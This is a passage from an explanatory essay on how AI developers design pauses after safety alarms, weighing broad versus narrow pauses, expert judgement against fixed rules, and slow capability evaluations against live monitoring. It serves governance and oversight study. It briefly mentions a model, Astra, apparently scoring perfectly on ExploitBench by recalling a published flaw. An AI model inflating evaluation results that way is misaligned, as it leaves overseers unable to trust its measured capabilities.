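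A limited pause requires someone to decide what the alarm affects, often before anyone knows its cause. A developer that wants to keep working has a motive to draw the boundary too narrowly. Staff may also move urgent work from a paused project to one that is still running. Starting with a broad pause and narrowing it as the investigation proceeds is safer, and is roughly what OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in, but it stops more work in the first few days.

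### Expert judgement and fixed rules

Most of these remedies rely on people to check alarms, define boundaries or approve restarts. Psychologists have long studied whether experts filter alarms better than a fixed rule. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, published by William Grove and colleagues in 2000, pooled 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about human health and behaviour with mechanical predictions, which a formula or table produces in the same way every time.

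The mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two did about equally well. The difference remained even when the experts had more experience.

These studies are good evidence against assuming that senior staff will improve on a rule. But a formula needs many past cases with known outcomes, which were available in the subjects they covered. An AI developer has thousands of monitoring alerts to learn from, but only a few models near any dangerous-capability threshold, and it may never learn whether some of those were dangerous. A trigger level such as 60% on Cybench is also partly an expert guess, so a fixed rule can repeat the same bad judgement in every case.

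The case for judgement is strongest in situations that the rule's designers did not foresee. Paul Meehl, the psychologist who began this line of research in the 1950s, gave the example of a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema, which should be ignored by anyone who knows that the man has just broken his leg. OpenAI used this kind of judgement when it doubted Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. The score alone could not show that the model had recalled a published flaw.

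The danger is that managers will find an exceptional reason to dismiss every alarm they dislike. Suppose a warranted pause saves 100 times what a needless one costs. In the example with a base rate of 2%, a reviewer who correctly dismissed all 49 false alarms would still do more harm than good by also dismissing more than about 3% of the real ones. Few reviewers are likely to be that accurate, especially if they work for the company that pays for the pause.

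Who makes the judgement therefore matters. OpenAI's leadership can reject the internal safety group's recommendations, with oversight from a board committee. Under METR's template, an internal committee and an outside organisation decide together which dangerous abilities the company can rule out. The template gives outsiders more influence, but their review takes time.

A developer could also let experts order a pause that no rule requires, but make them get an outside reviewer's agreement before cancelling one that a rule does require. Experts could then still use their judgement when the tests miss something new, but some needless pauses that a sensible manager would have cancelled would remain.

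### Slow evaluations and live monitoring

A capability evaluation can take weeks, and a developer runs few of them. The results mainly indicate what might happen if the developer released the model or someone stole it. So the developer usually has time for a warning level and a confirmation test before the pause, provided the model stays isolated in the meantime. The confirmation test should be more sensitive than the first test and as different from it as possible.

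Such a check needs a deadline, or the developer can keep working while the answer is unclear. METR's template requires a full evaluation whenever a model has used four times as much *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for better methods) as the last one evaluated, and at least every six months. If the company can't confirm within four weeks of starting the evaluation that its security is adequate, it must halt development of its most advanced models. Anthropic was still unsure about Claude Opus 4 after nine months, so a four-week limit could cause long pauses over harmless models. For biological risks, the company may need to start the slow human trials well before a model reaches the trigger level.

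OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes a more demanding approach, in which a developer would have to provide structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. This resembles a rule-out standard, because doubt stops the work even if no alarm has gone off. It would probably cause more needless delays, but the developer could plan for them. OpenAI acknowledges that it will be hard to make such documents as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

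In live monitoring, a model may do harm within minutes, and there can be hundreds of alerts. An immediate or nearly immediate pause is more suitable there, as long as it stops only one job and staff can restart it quickly. Separate thresholds for stopping and restarting also help when an indicator fluctuates. Several detectors can still check one another, but they must do so within seconds or minutes. With so many alerts, the developer can also measure how often each detector is wrong and adjust it, which is rarely possible with capability evaluations.

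A single event may need both kinds of response. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI quickly stopped the most dangerous work, but the dispute over whether its models had reached the Critical level went on for weeks. A developer could avoid such a long dispute by deciding in advance that certain live alarms start a capability review with a fixed deadline, and that the paused work cannot resume until the review is finished. A false alarm would then pause work for much longer than 30 minutes.
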